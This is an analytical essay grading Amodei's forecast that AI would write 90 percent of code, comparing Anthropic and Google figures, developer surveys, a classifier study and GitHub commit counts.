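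For merged code across the company, the increase is large and clear, although the middle figure is an outsider's estimate. The Claude Code team's figure hardly changed between late 2025 and October 2026, even though the models improved a great deal. Generated files and other lines that Claude didn't write may consistently make up a tenth of the team's code, or people may have kept repeating a round number that nobody had measured again. In June, Favaro and Clark predicted that people at Anthropic would stop writing code entirely once Claude's code was as good as theirs, and they thought it was already roughly as good. The team's figure was still 90 percent four months later, which suggests either that its members hadn't quite stopped writing code or that the measure can't detect that they had.

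### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic benefits from reporting a high percentage because it sells Claude Code to other companies, and the most obvious advertisement is that its own engineers use it for nearly everything. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, presented the 80 percent figure as strong evidence for the product, which it said had $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue. Fortune (2026) pointed out that when the June report came out, Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

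Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the company's core business plan was "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. Investors who accept that plan will see a high share of AI-written code as a sign that it is working.

Incentives can also raise the share of code that Claude actually writes. Greenblatt noted that Anthropic's staff may use Claude as much as possible to test it and learn how to get the most out of it. An engineer who spends ten minutes getting Claude to make a change that would take two minutes by hand raises Claude's share but loses eight minutes. The resulting figure would be accurate, but other companies would have less reason to expect a similar one.

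When Patel raised similar doubts about productivity, Amodei replied that the commercial pressure on Anthropic was so intense that there was "zero time for feeling like we're productive when we're not". In the June report, the company added that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. These are reasonable points about whether the tools are useful, but they do less to show that an executive's estimate in an interview is accurate. A company can find a tool extremely valuable without its chief executive knowing whether the tool writes 60 or 90 percent of the code.

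There is some reason to discount the offhand claims, because the more careful version was lower or covered less in each of three cases. When Benioff pressed Amodei, he narrowed his claim from 90 percent at Anthropic to 90 percent on many teams. When Fortune checked Cherny's "pretty much 100%", the spokesperson gave 70 to 90 percent. When the company put its figures in writing, it said that the leaders' 90 percent included scripts and that the share of merged code was "more than 80%".

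Greenblatt was more worried by Amodei's reluctance to admit that a bold forecast had failed than by the forecasts themselves, which he wanted more of. Part of Anthropic's plan for reducing the dangers of AI depends on the public trusting what it says about its models' capabilities and risks. If its leaders don't correct a convenient mistake about something as easy to measure as lines of code, people have less reason to believe them on harder questions. Greenblatt said he did trust precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because a company has more ways of catching a falsehood in a formal document than in an interview.

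The June report provides much of what he had asked for. It gives a month, a unit and two known sources of error. It doesn't include monthly figures or a breakdown by team, which would show whether Claude's share rose steadily and how much a few teams contributed to it.

METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected partly that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. The share of merged code is more reliable in this respect, since it comes from a count of lines and not from people's impressions. But METR could find the report's faults because Anthropic had written down its argument and let outsiders examine it. To check the 80 percent figure in the same way, a reviewer would need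 to see how the company attributes lines to Claude.

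## The share of code at other companies and across the industry

Anthropic's engineers build a coding agent and use it all day, so their figures can't show how much code AI writes elsewhere. Google also builds AI models, but it is a much larger and older software company. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has reported AI's share of its code since 2024.

### Google

In October 2024, Pichai (2024) told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google" and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. In April 2025 he put the figure at around 30 percent (Kanchwala, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, 2026). On 22 April 2026 he said it had reached 75 percent, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, with engineers still approving the code. By then he was calling the workflow "truly agentic" (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code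 is AI-generated*, 2026) and said that engineers were supervising teams of agents.

The ratio of AI-written code to other code tripled at each of these steps. It was one to three at 25 percent, one to one at 50 percent about a year later, and three to one at 75 percent about six months after that. Pichai's percentages could mean that Google's engineers write as much by hand as in 2024 and the company now adds three times as much new code, or that the total amount of new code is unchanged and they write a third as much by hand.

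The last rise, from about 50 to 75 percent, may also have been less sudden than it seems. Tech4Gamers' *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75%* (2026) reports that Google's chief financial officer still put the share at about 50 percent on 4 February 2026, and presents the increase as a sign of how fast the company was automating. The finance chief may have repeated the autumn figure, or Google may have changed how it counts, though a real rise of 25 points in eleven weeks is possible because coding agents were improving quickly.

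Google may have changed its method. Pichai's figure of 30 percent in April 2025 is close to the 28.7 percent that Tabachnyk and colleagues measured for March, so his early figures probably came from the same editor logs. Those logs don't suit coding agents, so Google would have had to extend or replace the method to measure agentic work sensibly, and Pichai's wording doesn't make clear which it did.

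"New code" is also undefined. It could mean everything engineers merge, or leave out files that ordinary software generates. Pichai's example of agentic work in April was a code migration, in which engineers move existing software to a new system or format. Migrations change many lines in a fairly mechanical way, so a few big ones could raise AI's share considerably even if AI did little more of the other work. The engineers' approval shows that a person accepted the code, but not how closely they read it or how much they rewrote first.

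### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

At the Meta conference in April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guessed on stage with Zuckerberg that software had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in Microsoft's repositories, and perhaps all of it in some projects. People usually shorten this to 30 percent.

Taken literally, Nadella's statement covered all the code Microsoft stores, much of which is decades old. AI is very unlikely to have written a quarter of that within a few years of the first useful tools, so he presumably meant new code. "Software" could also include ordinary code generators that don't use AI. His answer was an offhand estimate, so it deserves less weight than Pichai's prepared remarks.

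The only figures for Meta are targets. Semafor reported that the company was aiming for levels similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. Meta's internal goal was for 65 percent of its engineers to use AI for more than 75 percent of the code they committed. Meta could meet that goal with AI used for just under half of its code, if the other 35 percent of engineers used no AI and everyone wrote the same amount. Using AI for a piece of code is also a looser test than having AI write it.

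At OpenAI, the claims come from individual staff. Nolan's January 2026 article quoted engineers there who said AI wrote all of their code. Like Cherny at Anthropic, they probably used AI for more of their code than most of their colleagues did.

### What developers report

Surveys cover employers that publish no figures, but they rely on developers' own estimates. In October 2025 Sonar asked developers what percentage of the code they had "committed or contributed" was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) gives the average answer for 2025 as 42 percent, from 979 of its 1,149 respondents. Sonar probably didn't ask respondents who only manage developers, since the 85 percent of the sample who write code come to almost exactly 979 people.

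Sonar published the 42 percent alongside figures of 6 percent for 2023 and 19 percent for 2024, and forecasts of 55 percent for 2026 and 65 percent for 2027. The same people supplied all five numbers in the same month, so only the 42 percent describes the present. The earlier figures were recalled from memory, and the later ones are guesses. Someone who has just started using a coding agent may well remember AI doing almost nothing in 2023.

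The sample probably pushes the average up. Sonar accepted only people who had used AI at work in the past year. If a tenth of all developers used no AI, the average for all developers would fall from 42 to 38 percent. More than half of the respondents were in North America, and 62 percent worked in the technology sector. Sonar also recruited partly from its own user forum, where it later thanked members for taking part (*Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). That could push the average either way, since people who use a code checker may be unusually cautious or unusually keen to automate.

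A much larger survey followed in the summer of 2026. JetBrains, which makes editors and other tools for programmers, asked more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports these averages:

- "Fully generated by AI agents": about 47 percent
- "Written by you with some AI assistance": about 38 percent
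- "Fully written by you without any AI assistance": about 27 percent

The averages add up to 112 percent because respondents chose ranges, such as 1–20 percent or 81–99 percent, and JetBrains used the middle of each range. If a developer's agents write 90 percent of the code and the developer writes 5 percent with help and 5 percent alone, JetBrains would record 90, 10.5 and 10.5, a total of 111. It threw out wildly inconsistent answers but kept ones like this. Scaling the three averages to total 100 gives roughly 42 percent for agents, 34 percent for assisted code and 24 percent for code written alone.

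Sonar's 42 percent and JetBrains' 47 percent, from surveys nine months apart, can't be compared directly. Sonar's question included code that a person wrote with significant help from AI, and JetBrains' 47 percent excludes it. Counted Sonar's way, JetBrains' figure would be between 47 percent, if none of the assisted code had significant help, and 76 percent, if all of it did. AI's share probably changed a lot between the surveys, although the two companies also surveyed different people.

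JetBrains had the better sample of the two. It ran the survey in eight languages, set quotas for each region and weighted the answers so that users of its own products didn't count too heavily. The survey still relied on self-reports, and JetBrains sells AI tools for programmers, so it has some interest in the result.

Developers also varied widely around the average. JetBrains grouped respondents by how they write code. About 31 percent got 84 percent of their code from agents on average, while about 23 percent still wrote three quarters of theirs by hand. The rest were in between, with agents writing 40 percent. Only around 22 percent of developers relied on agents for more than 80 percent of their code. Even among those whose main tool was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share was 42 percent, and among those who mainly used Claude Code it was 32 percent.

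Some of the variation comes from the kind of software people write. Agents wrote 54 to 55 percent of the code for developers who mainly used Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which are common in websites and online services. C and C++ programmers, who often work on operating systems, games and devices, still wrote 38 percent of their code entirely by hand.

Web developers also answered an open survey, with a sample of 7,258 according to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026). beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026) quotes the organisers as saying that the share of AI-generated code "jumped from 28% on average in 2025 to 56% this year". The organisers warned that people who already care about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it. The 56 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the profession. The doubling is more informative if similar people answered in both years, but some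 of it could come from AI enthusiasts making up more of the second sample.

The lowest recent survey figure is for merged code. Every quarter, DX, a company that studies developers' productivity, asks developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. Its deputy chief technology officer reported that the answer was holding steady at about 30 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Reock, 2026). Other surveys may have found higher shares partly because developers also use AI for scripts and abandoned attempts that they never merge. Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. DX also asked several months before JetBrains, in a year when agents were spreading quickly. Even so, a flat result in early 2026 is hard to reconcile with a doubling among web developers, and it suggests that ordinary organisations were increasing their use of AI more slowly than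 the people who volunteer for surveys about it.

Managers give higher numbers than that. In a survey for the software company New Relic, described by EconoTimes, 67 percent of 200 American technology decision-makers said that AI generated or significantly refactored 51 to 75 percent of their organisation's weekly code. Refactoring reorganises code without changing what it does, so these figures include code that people wrote and AI reorganised. All the respondents worked at larger companies that already used AI in software engineering. They were also estimating other people's work, which is harder than estimating one's own.

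### Detecting AI's style

Researchers can measure AI's share of code without asking anyone, either by looking for signs of AI in the code itself or by counting the labels that coding agents leave behind.

The most careful attempt at detection is the *Science* study that Dubach cited. The researchers trained a classifier on Python functions that they knew to be written by either humans or AI. Most of the human examples dated from 2018, before AI could write useful code, but the researchers added some later ones so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn to recognise older coding styles. To make the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. Each pair therefore did roughly the same job, so the classifier had to learn from how the code was written rather than what it did.

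Daniotti et al. (2026) tested the classifier on functions it hadn't seen. Given one written by AI and one by a human, it would rate the AI function as more likely to be AI-written 96 percent of the time. The researchers then ran it on about 5 million functions from 31 million contributions made to open-source projects on GitHub between 2019 and 2024, and corrected the totals for its known error rates.

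Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2024 AI was writing 29 percent of the Python functions that contributors in the United States put on GitHub. ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* puts the 2022 figure at 5 percent. The share rose sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The most precise figures for other countries are in the team's 2025 preprint, *Who is using AI to code?*, which gives estimates of 24.3 percent for Germany, 23.2 percent for France, 21.6 percent for India, 15.4 percent for Russia and 11.7 percent for China. The preprint's estimate for the United States was 30.1 percent, so revisions before publication changed it little.

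The method has several weak points. The researchers kept only functions in which a contributor had changed more than 80 percent of the lines, so small edits don't count. A function that a person and an AI wrote together has to be classified as one or the other. The AI examples all came from OpenAI's models, though Daniotti et al. found that the classifier also recognised code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots, but somewhat less accurately.

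The study cites the similar shares that Microsoft and Amazon had claimed for their own code as some support for its estimate. That support is weak, because Nadella's estimate was a rough guess about Microsoft's private code in every language, while the study counted open-source functions in one language. The two numbers could agree by accident.

China came last of the six countries in the *Science* study, but in the JetBrains survey, by the summer of 2026, developers in China, Japan and South Korea were about twice as likely as Europeans to have agents write more than 80 percent of their code. Chinese developers may have caught up within eighteen months. The earlier figure may also have been too low, because many Chinese programmers use the rival site Gitee, which the researchers warned could distort the result. Code from Chinese AI models may also have been harder for the classifier to detect.

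The two sources also seem to conflict on how AI use varies with experience. In 2024, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code and the most experienced users for 27 percent. In 2026, JetBrains found that senior developers were more likely than juniors to hand nearly everything to agents. Both results could be right. JetBrains found that juniors tended to write code themselves with AI's help, as nearly all developers who used AI did in 2024. Delegating a whole task may be easier for someone who knows what a good result looks like.

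The study's data end in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released Claude Code and shortly before Amodei made his forecast, so they are a good baseline for it. At that point, AI was writing roughly three in ten of the Python functions from American contributors, somewhat fewer of those from Germany, France and India, and far fewer of those from Russia and China.

### Counting labeled commits

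Anyone can search GitHub for public commits that carry Claude Code's co-author label. In February 2026, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) put Claude Code's share at 4 percent of public commits and predicted that it would pass 20 percent of daily commits by the end of the year. Paul Kinlan then made a more detailed count, which Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) summarised. Claude Code made 180,000 of 27.7 million public commits, or about 0.7 percent, in the week of 29 September 2025, and 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5 percent, in the week of 16 March 2026. All AI coding tools together made about 5 percent.

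The 5 percent figure doesn't necessarily contradict the higher figures here, because it counts only commits with a label showing that an agent took part, and much of AI's work carries no label. Programmers who accept autocomplete suggestions or paste from a chatbot commit the result under their own names. OpenAI's Codex leaves no public label when people run it on their own computers. Cursor, a popular code editor built around AI, labeled almost no commits before February 2026. Teams also often "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one with a new message, which can delete the agent's label. The count of labeled commits is therefore a minimum for the number that AI helped to write.

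Kinlan's numbers suggest that the true figure is well above the floor. Public commits increased by 30.1 million a week over those six months, and Claude Code's labeled commits account for only 2.4 million of the increase. Conffab thought AI tools had probably driven part of the growth. If they drove even a third of it, most of the commits they produced had no label.

The floor applies to commits, though, and can't simply be converted into lines, because commits vary so much in size. Nearly all of this evidence concerns public code. Outsiders can't search private repositories, which hold around 82 percent of the source code on GitHub, according to heise online's *GitHub*. Claw Times (2026) reported that GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, put the platform's total in 2026 at 275 million commits a week, nearly five times Kinlan's public count for March.

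The most recent counts are of pull requests. At the end of November 2026, Amplifying, which runs a daily index of coding agents, sampled 1,990 of the latest public pull requests on GitHub. Its report, *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), found a coding agent's mark on 17.8 percent of them, nearly all from Claude Code. That share is much higher than Kinlan's, but a pull request can contain many commits, so the two figures can't be read as one series.

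Amplifying's results also vary. Amplifying (2026) found marks on 21 percent of a sample of 600 in August, and Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) gave 32.5 percent for late September. The October figure, which covered pull requests in 32 programming languages, was 30.1 percent. Chance alone would move the result from a sample of 600 by only about three points either way, so it doesn't explain all of the variation. Samples taken at different times may catch different bursts of automated activity, and the October figure leaves out code in other languages.

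Some of the signals have probably also stopped working. In late October, Amplifying counted about 27,000 pull requests a week from Jules, Google's coding agent, and about 13,000 from GitHub's Copilot agent. A month later it counted 9 from Jules and 170 from Copilot. A broken tracker seems more likely than two competing products almost vanishing in the same month, though Amplifying treats the decline in Copilot's pull requests as real.

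The prediction that Claude Code would reach 20 percent of commits looks hard to meet. Amplifying counted 3.8 million Claude-marked commits in one week in late November. That would be 6.6 percent of the public total in March, and the total has presumably grown since. Claude Code's share of pull requests, around 17 percent, is much closer to the target.

### The figures side by side

| Date | Population | What is counted | Method | AI's share | Source |
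|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | New code | Company figure | More than 25% | Pichai |
| End of 2024 | US contributors to public GitHub projects | Python functions | Classifier | 29% | Daniotti et al. |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | Code in its repositories | Executive's estimate | 20–30% | Nadella |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | New code | Company figure | 50% | Semafor |
| 2025 | Developers who use AI | Committed code, generated or significantly assisted | Survey | 42% | Sonar |
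| January–March 2026 | Developers at 500+ organisations | Merged code | Survey | About 30% | Reock |
| March 2026 | Public GitHub | Commits | Labels | About 5% (floor) | Conffab |
| April 2026 | Google | New code | Company figure | 75% | Semafor |
| 2026 | Web developers | Respondents' code | Open survey | 56% | beSpacific |
| May–July 2026 | Professional developers worldwide | Code for work, fully written by agents | Survey | 47% | JetBrains |
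| November 2026 | Public GitHub | Pull requests | Labels | 17.8% (floor) | Amplifying |

AI writes a much larger share of the code at the companies that build the leading models than at the average firm. In the spring of 2026, the share was 75 percent at Google and more than 80 percent at Anthropic, while developers elsewhere reported averages between about 30 and 56 percent. The most closely matched measures are Anthropic's and DX's, which both cover merged code and differ by about 50 points. Anthropic's figure comes from a count and DX's from developers' impressions, but those developers would have had to miss more than half of AI's contribution to account for the gap.

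AI's share has also risen steeply. The best evidence comes from sources that covered the same population at different times. Google's figure tripled in eighteen months, though the company may have changed how it counts. The average in the web developers' survey doubled in a year, and the share of public commits labeled as Claude Code's rose more than sixfold in six months. The exception is DX, whose respondents reported no recent increase in merged code.

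Nobody has measured AI's share of all the world's code, and averaging the rows of the table wouldn't produce it. Most surveys give every developer equal weight, however much code each one writes. In the JetBrains survey, that method gives an average AI share of 47 percent. Suppose the heaviest agent users, the 31 percent of developers who get 84 percent of their code from agents, each produce three times as much code as each of the other developers. AI's share of all the code these developers produce would then be about 61 percent. JetBrains asked for percentages and not amounts of code, so its results can't show how much the two figures actually differ.

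## Whether the prediction came true

By September 2025, the deadline for the 90 percent forecast, AI was writing less than half of professional developers' code and probably about half of Anthropic's merged code. By then, the forecast had come true only on some of Anthropic's teams. Anthropic as a whole reached 90 percent up to a year late, and the software profession still hasn't reached it.

The table below gives a verdict on the prediction for each of five readings of "the code". Each percentage is a subjective estimate of how likely the verdict is to be right. Amodei didn't define "essentially all", so the middle column uses a generous threshold of 95 percent.

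| Which code | 90% by 10 September 2025 | Essentially all by 10 March 2026 | 90% on the latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | Missed (95%); no measurement | Missed (90%); no measurement | Toss-up (50%); no measurement |
| Professional software | Missed (99%); surveys only | Missed (99%); surveys only | Not reached (95%); surveys only |
| Anthropic's merged lines | Missed (95%); outsider's estimate only | Missed (90%); nearest count is from May | Reached by September 2026 (90%) |
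| Anthropic's code, including scripts | Probably missed (60%); no measurement | Probably missed (75%); no measurement | Reached (95%); leaders' estimate only |
| Some Anthropic teams | Came true (85%); no published count | Probably came true (65%); no measurement | Reached (98%) |

The first row covers all code people make for use, including hobby projects and apps by people who can't program, but not code that models write during training.

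### The September 2025 deadline

The best-known verdict came in the first week of September, a few days before the forecast's deadline, when Stephanie Palazzolo and Rocket Drew of The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how Amodei's forecast had held up. Its answer began "Grade: F (Failed Prediction)". Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production.

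The 40 percent figure is weak evidence because it comes from a chatbot's reading of surveys, and it is suspiciously close to the popular 41 percent figure that Dubach traced to an extrapolation from Copilot users. But better sources also put the share far below 90 percent. Sonar's respondents, all of whom used AI, estimated it at 42 percent for 2025, and DX's respondents estimated AI's share of merged code at about 30 percent in early 2026.

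The prediction may have been closer to true for some kinds of software. Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of the data-analysis startup Julius AI, told The Information he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90 percent of frontend code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see. He thought the share was significantly lower for the backend code that runs behind it.

ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also concluded, after the six months had passed, that the prediction had not come true. It cautioned that AI's share of code across all industries would be extremely hard to measure. That is true, but the available estimates are around 30 or 40 percent, far enough below the predicted 90 percent to show that the forecast was wrong even without a precise measurement.

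Amodei later gave a good explanation for the gap. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that individual developers and young startups adopt a tool like Claude Code many months before "a large enterprise that does food sales". The large company has to get the tool past its lawyers, set it up for everyone and change its security permissions. He thought AI was spreading much faster than earlier technologies, but "not infinitely fast". For AI to write 90 percent of professional code by September 2025, as he had forecast, most of the world's software companies would have had to reorganise their work around very new tools within six months.

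Anthropic had none of these obstacles and still fell short of the forecast. Writing for Redwood Research in October, Greenblatt guessed that AI wrote about half of the company's merged lines, and on that basis called the forecast "probably false in a straightforward sense". Amodei's estimate in September was 70 to 90 percent, which reached the target only at its upper end.

Counting scripts makes it much less certain that the prediction came true, because Greenblatt's "closer to 90% than 50%" could mean any figure above 70%. The prediction clearly came true only for the minority of teams that he put at around 90%.

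### The March 2026 deadline

Amodei's twelve-month statement is harder to grade because he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code by then. The verdicts in the middle column therefore record whether it happened, not whether he was right to call it possible.

The prediction had not come true for the profession as a whole. Six weeks before the deadline, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, put AI's share of code at about 20 to 40 percent in most businesses outside Anthropic. He judged the 90 percent forecast "largely true" of Anthropic but "not accurate for code overall". His evidence about Anthropic was thin, since he cited only Cowork, one small new product. He was also writing in the eleventh month after a forecast of three to six months, so even if he was right about Anthropic, the company may have reached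 90 percent late.

A few engineers were clearly using AI to write all their code. Cherny said he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude, as Fortune (2026) reported that same week. A small team of engineers like this would have passed 95 percent, and Anthropic probably had at least one such team. But the Claude Code team, the only one with a published figure, was at about 90 percent.

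John Gruber judged the forecast more generously. On 13 March 2026, he wrote on Daring Fireball that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mainly oversimplified. Gruber had put the anniversary in his calendar expecting to laugh at the forecast, but he now thought AI might well be writing 90 percent or more of the lines produced worldwide that day, because people were using it to make so much extra software.

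He offered no measurement, and the number of public commits on GitHub only weakly supports his claim. Kinlan found 57.8 million in the week after the post, up from 27.7 million in a week of the previous September. If AI made all the additional commits, they would be 52 percent of the later week's total. AI's share of the code could be higher, because AI also made some of the original 27.7 million commits and its commits may be larger than people's, but both effects would have to be large for the share to reach 90 percent.

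Gruber's argument looks stronger a few months later. Anthropic noted in its June report that GitHub had about one billion commits in all of 2025, or 19 million a week, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people were still making 19 million a week and AI made the rest, AI's share would be 93 percent. But the two totals may not cover the same activity, since Kinlan's count of public commits alone for one ordinary week in 2025 exceeds the 19 million average. Ordinary automated software also makes commits. There isn't enough evidence to say whether AI now writes 90 percent of the world's new code.

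### The latest evidence

Anthropic has since reported that Claude made more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. The figure appears in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written brief from a Chinese financial news site. Nine days earlier, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) had reported a 90 percent figure from the first version of the prospectus.

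"Contributions" probably means roughly what "merged lines" meant in June, since Anthropic's report that month also described merged code as code contributed. The figure is stronger evidence than a statement in an interview, because a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus.

A second figure in the same filing makes the first more believable. According to 金融界, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and 4,500 in 2026. If Claude wrote 90 percent of the 4,500, the other 450 lines would be four and a half times the engineer's 2024 output. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code can't have written that much by hand, so most of the remainder must be files that ordinary software generated or lines by Claude that Anthropic's system failed to trace.

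The same reasoning applies to the June report. The typical engineer was then merging eight times as much as in 2024, or 800 lines a day in this example, of which up to 160 were not credited to Claude. If people wrote all 160 by hand, they were writing 60 percent more than before they had coding agents. If they were still writing half as much as in 2024, or 50 lines a day, AI's real share was about 94 percent. This rough arithmetic suggests that Anthropic crossed 90 percent earlier than its official count shows.

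In October 2025, Greenblatt guessed that the forecast would take 9 to 15 months to come true at Anthropic on a reasonable definition, which means between December 2025 and June 2026. The May 2026 figure of more than 80 percent came at month 14 and was apparently still too low to meet the forecast. By Anthropic's count, the forecast therefore came true between months 14 and 18, so Greenblatt was either right or slightly too optimistic. If the calculation above is sound, it came true within his window.

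The latest good figure for AI's share of the code in professional software is still JetBrains' 47 percent, from the summer of 2026. Even a generous allowance for heavy users of agents raises it only to about 61 percent.

The forecast had a deadline, so these later figures can't make it correct. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, still listed it as missed in August 2026, which is correct on all but the narrowest readings.

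### Which reading is fair

Greenblatt interpreted the forecast as a claim about Anthropic. The main support for this in the Council on Foreign Relations transcript is the phrase "what we are finding", but people often use that phrase for evidence about the wider world. A doctor who says "what we are finding is that people sleep too little" means people in general. Amodei could likewise have been using what he saw at Anthropic to predict what would happen everywhere.

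The rest of the sentence supports a broad reading. Amodei said "we are not far from the world" where AI writes 90 percent of the code, and "we'll be there" refers to that world. He then described what "the programmer" would still have to do, and he expected the same change to reach every industry. When he meant Anthropic in particular that evening, he tended to say so, as when he introduced a project on clinical reports as "something Anthropic has done with Novo Nordisk".

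His later defences also suggest that he was predicting more than Anthropic's share. In October 2025 he told Benioff that the forecast was true "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with", and in February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places". If he had meant only Anthropic, he would have had no reason to mention other companies, and he probably would have claimed complete success instead of saying "at some places".

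Some readers also doubted that the narrow reading helps Amodei. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei*, a commenter expected AI's share of code to be highest at companies doing routine work, such as programs that mainly store and display records, and much lower at companies making something new. The commenter granted that Anthropic had unusual reasons to use its own product. Those reasons seem to have mattered more, since Anthropic's share is well above every survey average. Greenblatt was therefore right to call his reading charitable.

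Amodei's literal wording supports the reading that he meant all code, but nobody can measure that total, and much of it has little to do with Froman's question about jobs. The fairest reading is that he meant professional software, which fits both his wording and the question. This is also one of the readings on which the forecast did worst.

Amodei complained about people who judged the forecast false because companies hadn't fired their engineers. The transcript also supports him on this point, since he hadn't said they would.

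But the published verdicts didn't use that test. Claude's F, Greenblatt's "probably false" and Kahn's split decision were all based on estimates of how much code AI was writing. ITPro came closest to the mistake when it described the forecast as being about code "previously churned out by software developers", but it too compared the forecast with the shares that companies had reported. Amodei's complaint answers the weaker objection, but not the stronger one that AI was writing a smaller share of code than he had predicted.

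### How much the miss should count

Greenblatt also tried to work out how much credit Amodei should lose. A common method scores forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. The difference between two forecasters' scores is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, measured in bits. A forecaster who gave the outcome twice the probability that a rival did scores one bit more.

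Amodei stated no probability, so Greenblatt used the odds he had inferred from "three to six months". A median of four and a half months implies about a 65 percent chance by month six, which leaves 35 percent for a miss. Greenblatt hadn't written down a number of his own beforehand, but suppose a rival had put 80 percent on a miss. The rival's gain is

log₂(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits,

which fits Greenblatt's guess that he would have won "a little over 1 bit".

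This is a modest penalty. Even a rival who was certain of a miss would have gained only 1.5 bits, because a miss with a 35 percent chance is not very surprising. If the forecast had come true, Amodei would have gained 1.7 bits from the rival who gave it 20 percent. Showing that he is a poor forecaster would take a run of such misses.

The result depends heavily on reading "I think we'll be there" as 65 percent, though. Many people who heard it would have taken it to mean something more like 90 percent. In that case Amodei put 10 percent on a miss, and the same rival gains 3 bits. The rival's gain is much smaller for the twelve-month statement. If "may" meant 30 percent, Amodei gave the actual outcome 70 percent, and a rival who gave it 95 percent gains less than half a bit.

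The method also doesn't account for how far off a forecast was. Amodei loses the same 1.2 bits whether AI's share of code in September 2025 was 50 percent, as it was at Anthropic, or 30 percent.

### Other forecasts from the same period

The prediction was unusual in being too optimistic. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The overestimates came mostly from company leaders and were small.

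Some forecasts were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, as Todd pointed out, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

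Todd suggested as a rule of thumb that what company leaders say will happen in six months takes six to 18. Amodei's forecast fits the rule if it was about Anthropic, where it took between 14 and 18 months to come true by the company's own count. It doesn't fit if it was about professional software in general. In September 2026, 18 months after the March 2025 forecast, the share of the average developer's code written by AI was about half what Amodei had predicted.

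The difference is probably that most of Todd's examples concern what AI can do, while AI's share of code also depends on how many people use it. Forecasters did much better on the slower effects. Todd found that most were right to expect little change in economic growth or employment by now.

The day after Amodei spoke, Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, estimated that AI would write 20 to 30 percent of code. For ordinary companies in 2025, his estimate was much closer than Amodei's, but it was far too low for Google and Anthropic. By the summer of 2026 it was too low for the average developer as well.

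## From lines of code to research output

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code. That figure is Claude's share of the lines merged that month, so it doesn't measure how much more the company was getting done. Measuring that would require comparing the company's work with its work before it had coding agents.

### What the share leaves open

The missing number is the output multiple, M, which is the lines merged per engineer now divided by the lines merged per engineer before coding agents. If AI's share is s, AI's lines come to s × M times the old level, and all the other lines come to

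(1 − s) × M.

Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day. An AI share of 80 percent fits all three of these cases:

| Output multiple (M) | Lines merged per day | AI's lines | Other lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 8 | 800 | 640 | 160 |

When M is 1, AI has replaced four fifths of the engineer's typing and the company gets the same amount of code as before, so any gain has to come from the time saved. When M is 5, the engineer writes as much code as before, and AI's code is added to it.

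An M of 8 matches Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026. The lines not attributed to Claude are then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times the old level, although some of them are machine-generated files or lines Claude wrote that weren't traced to it. Since the engineer wrote only 100 lines before, at most 100 of Claude's 640 lines can have replaced human ones, and at least 540 are extra.

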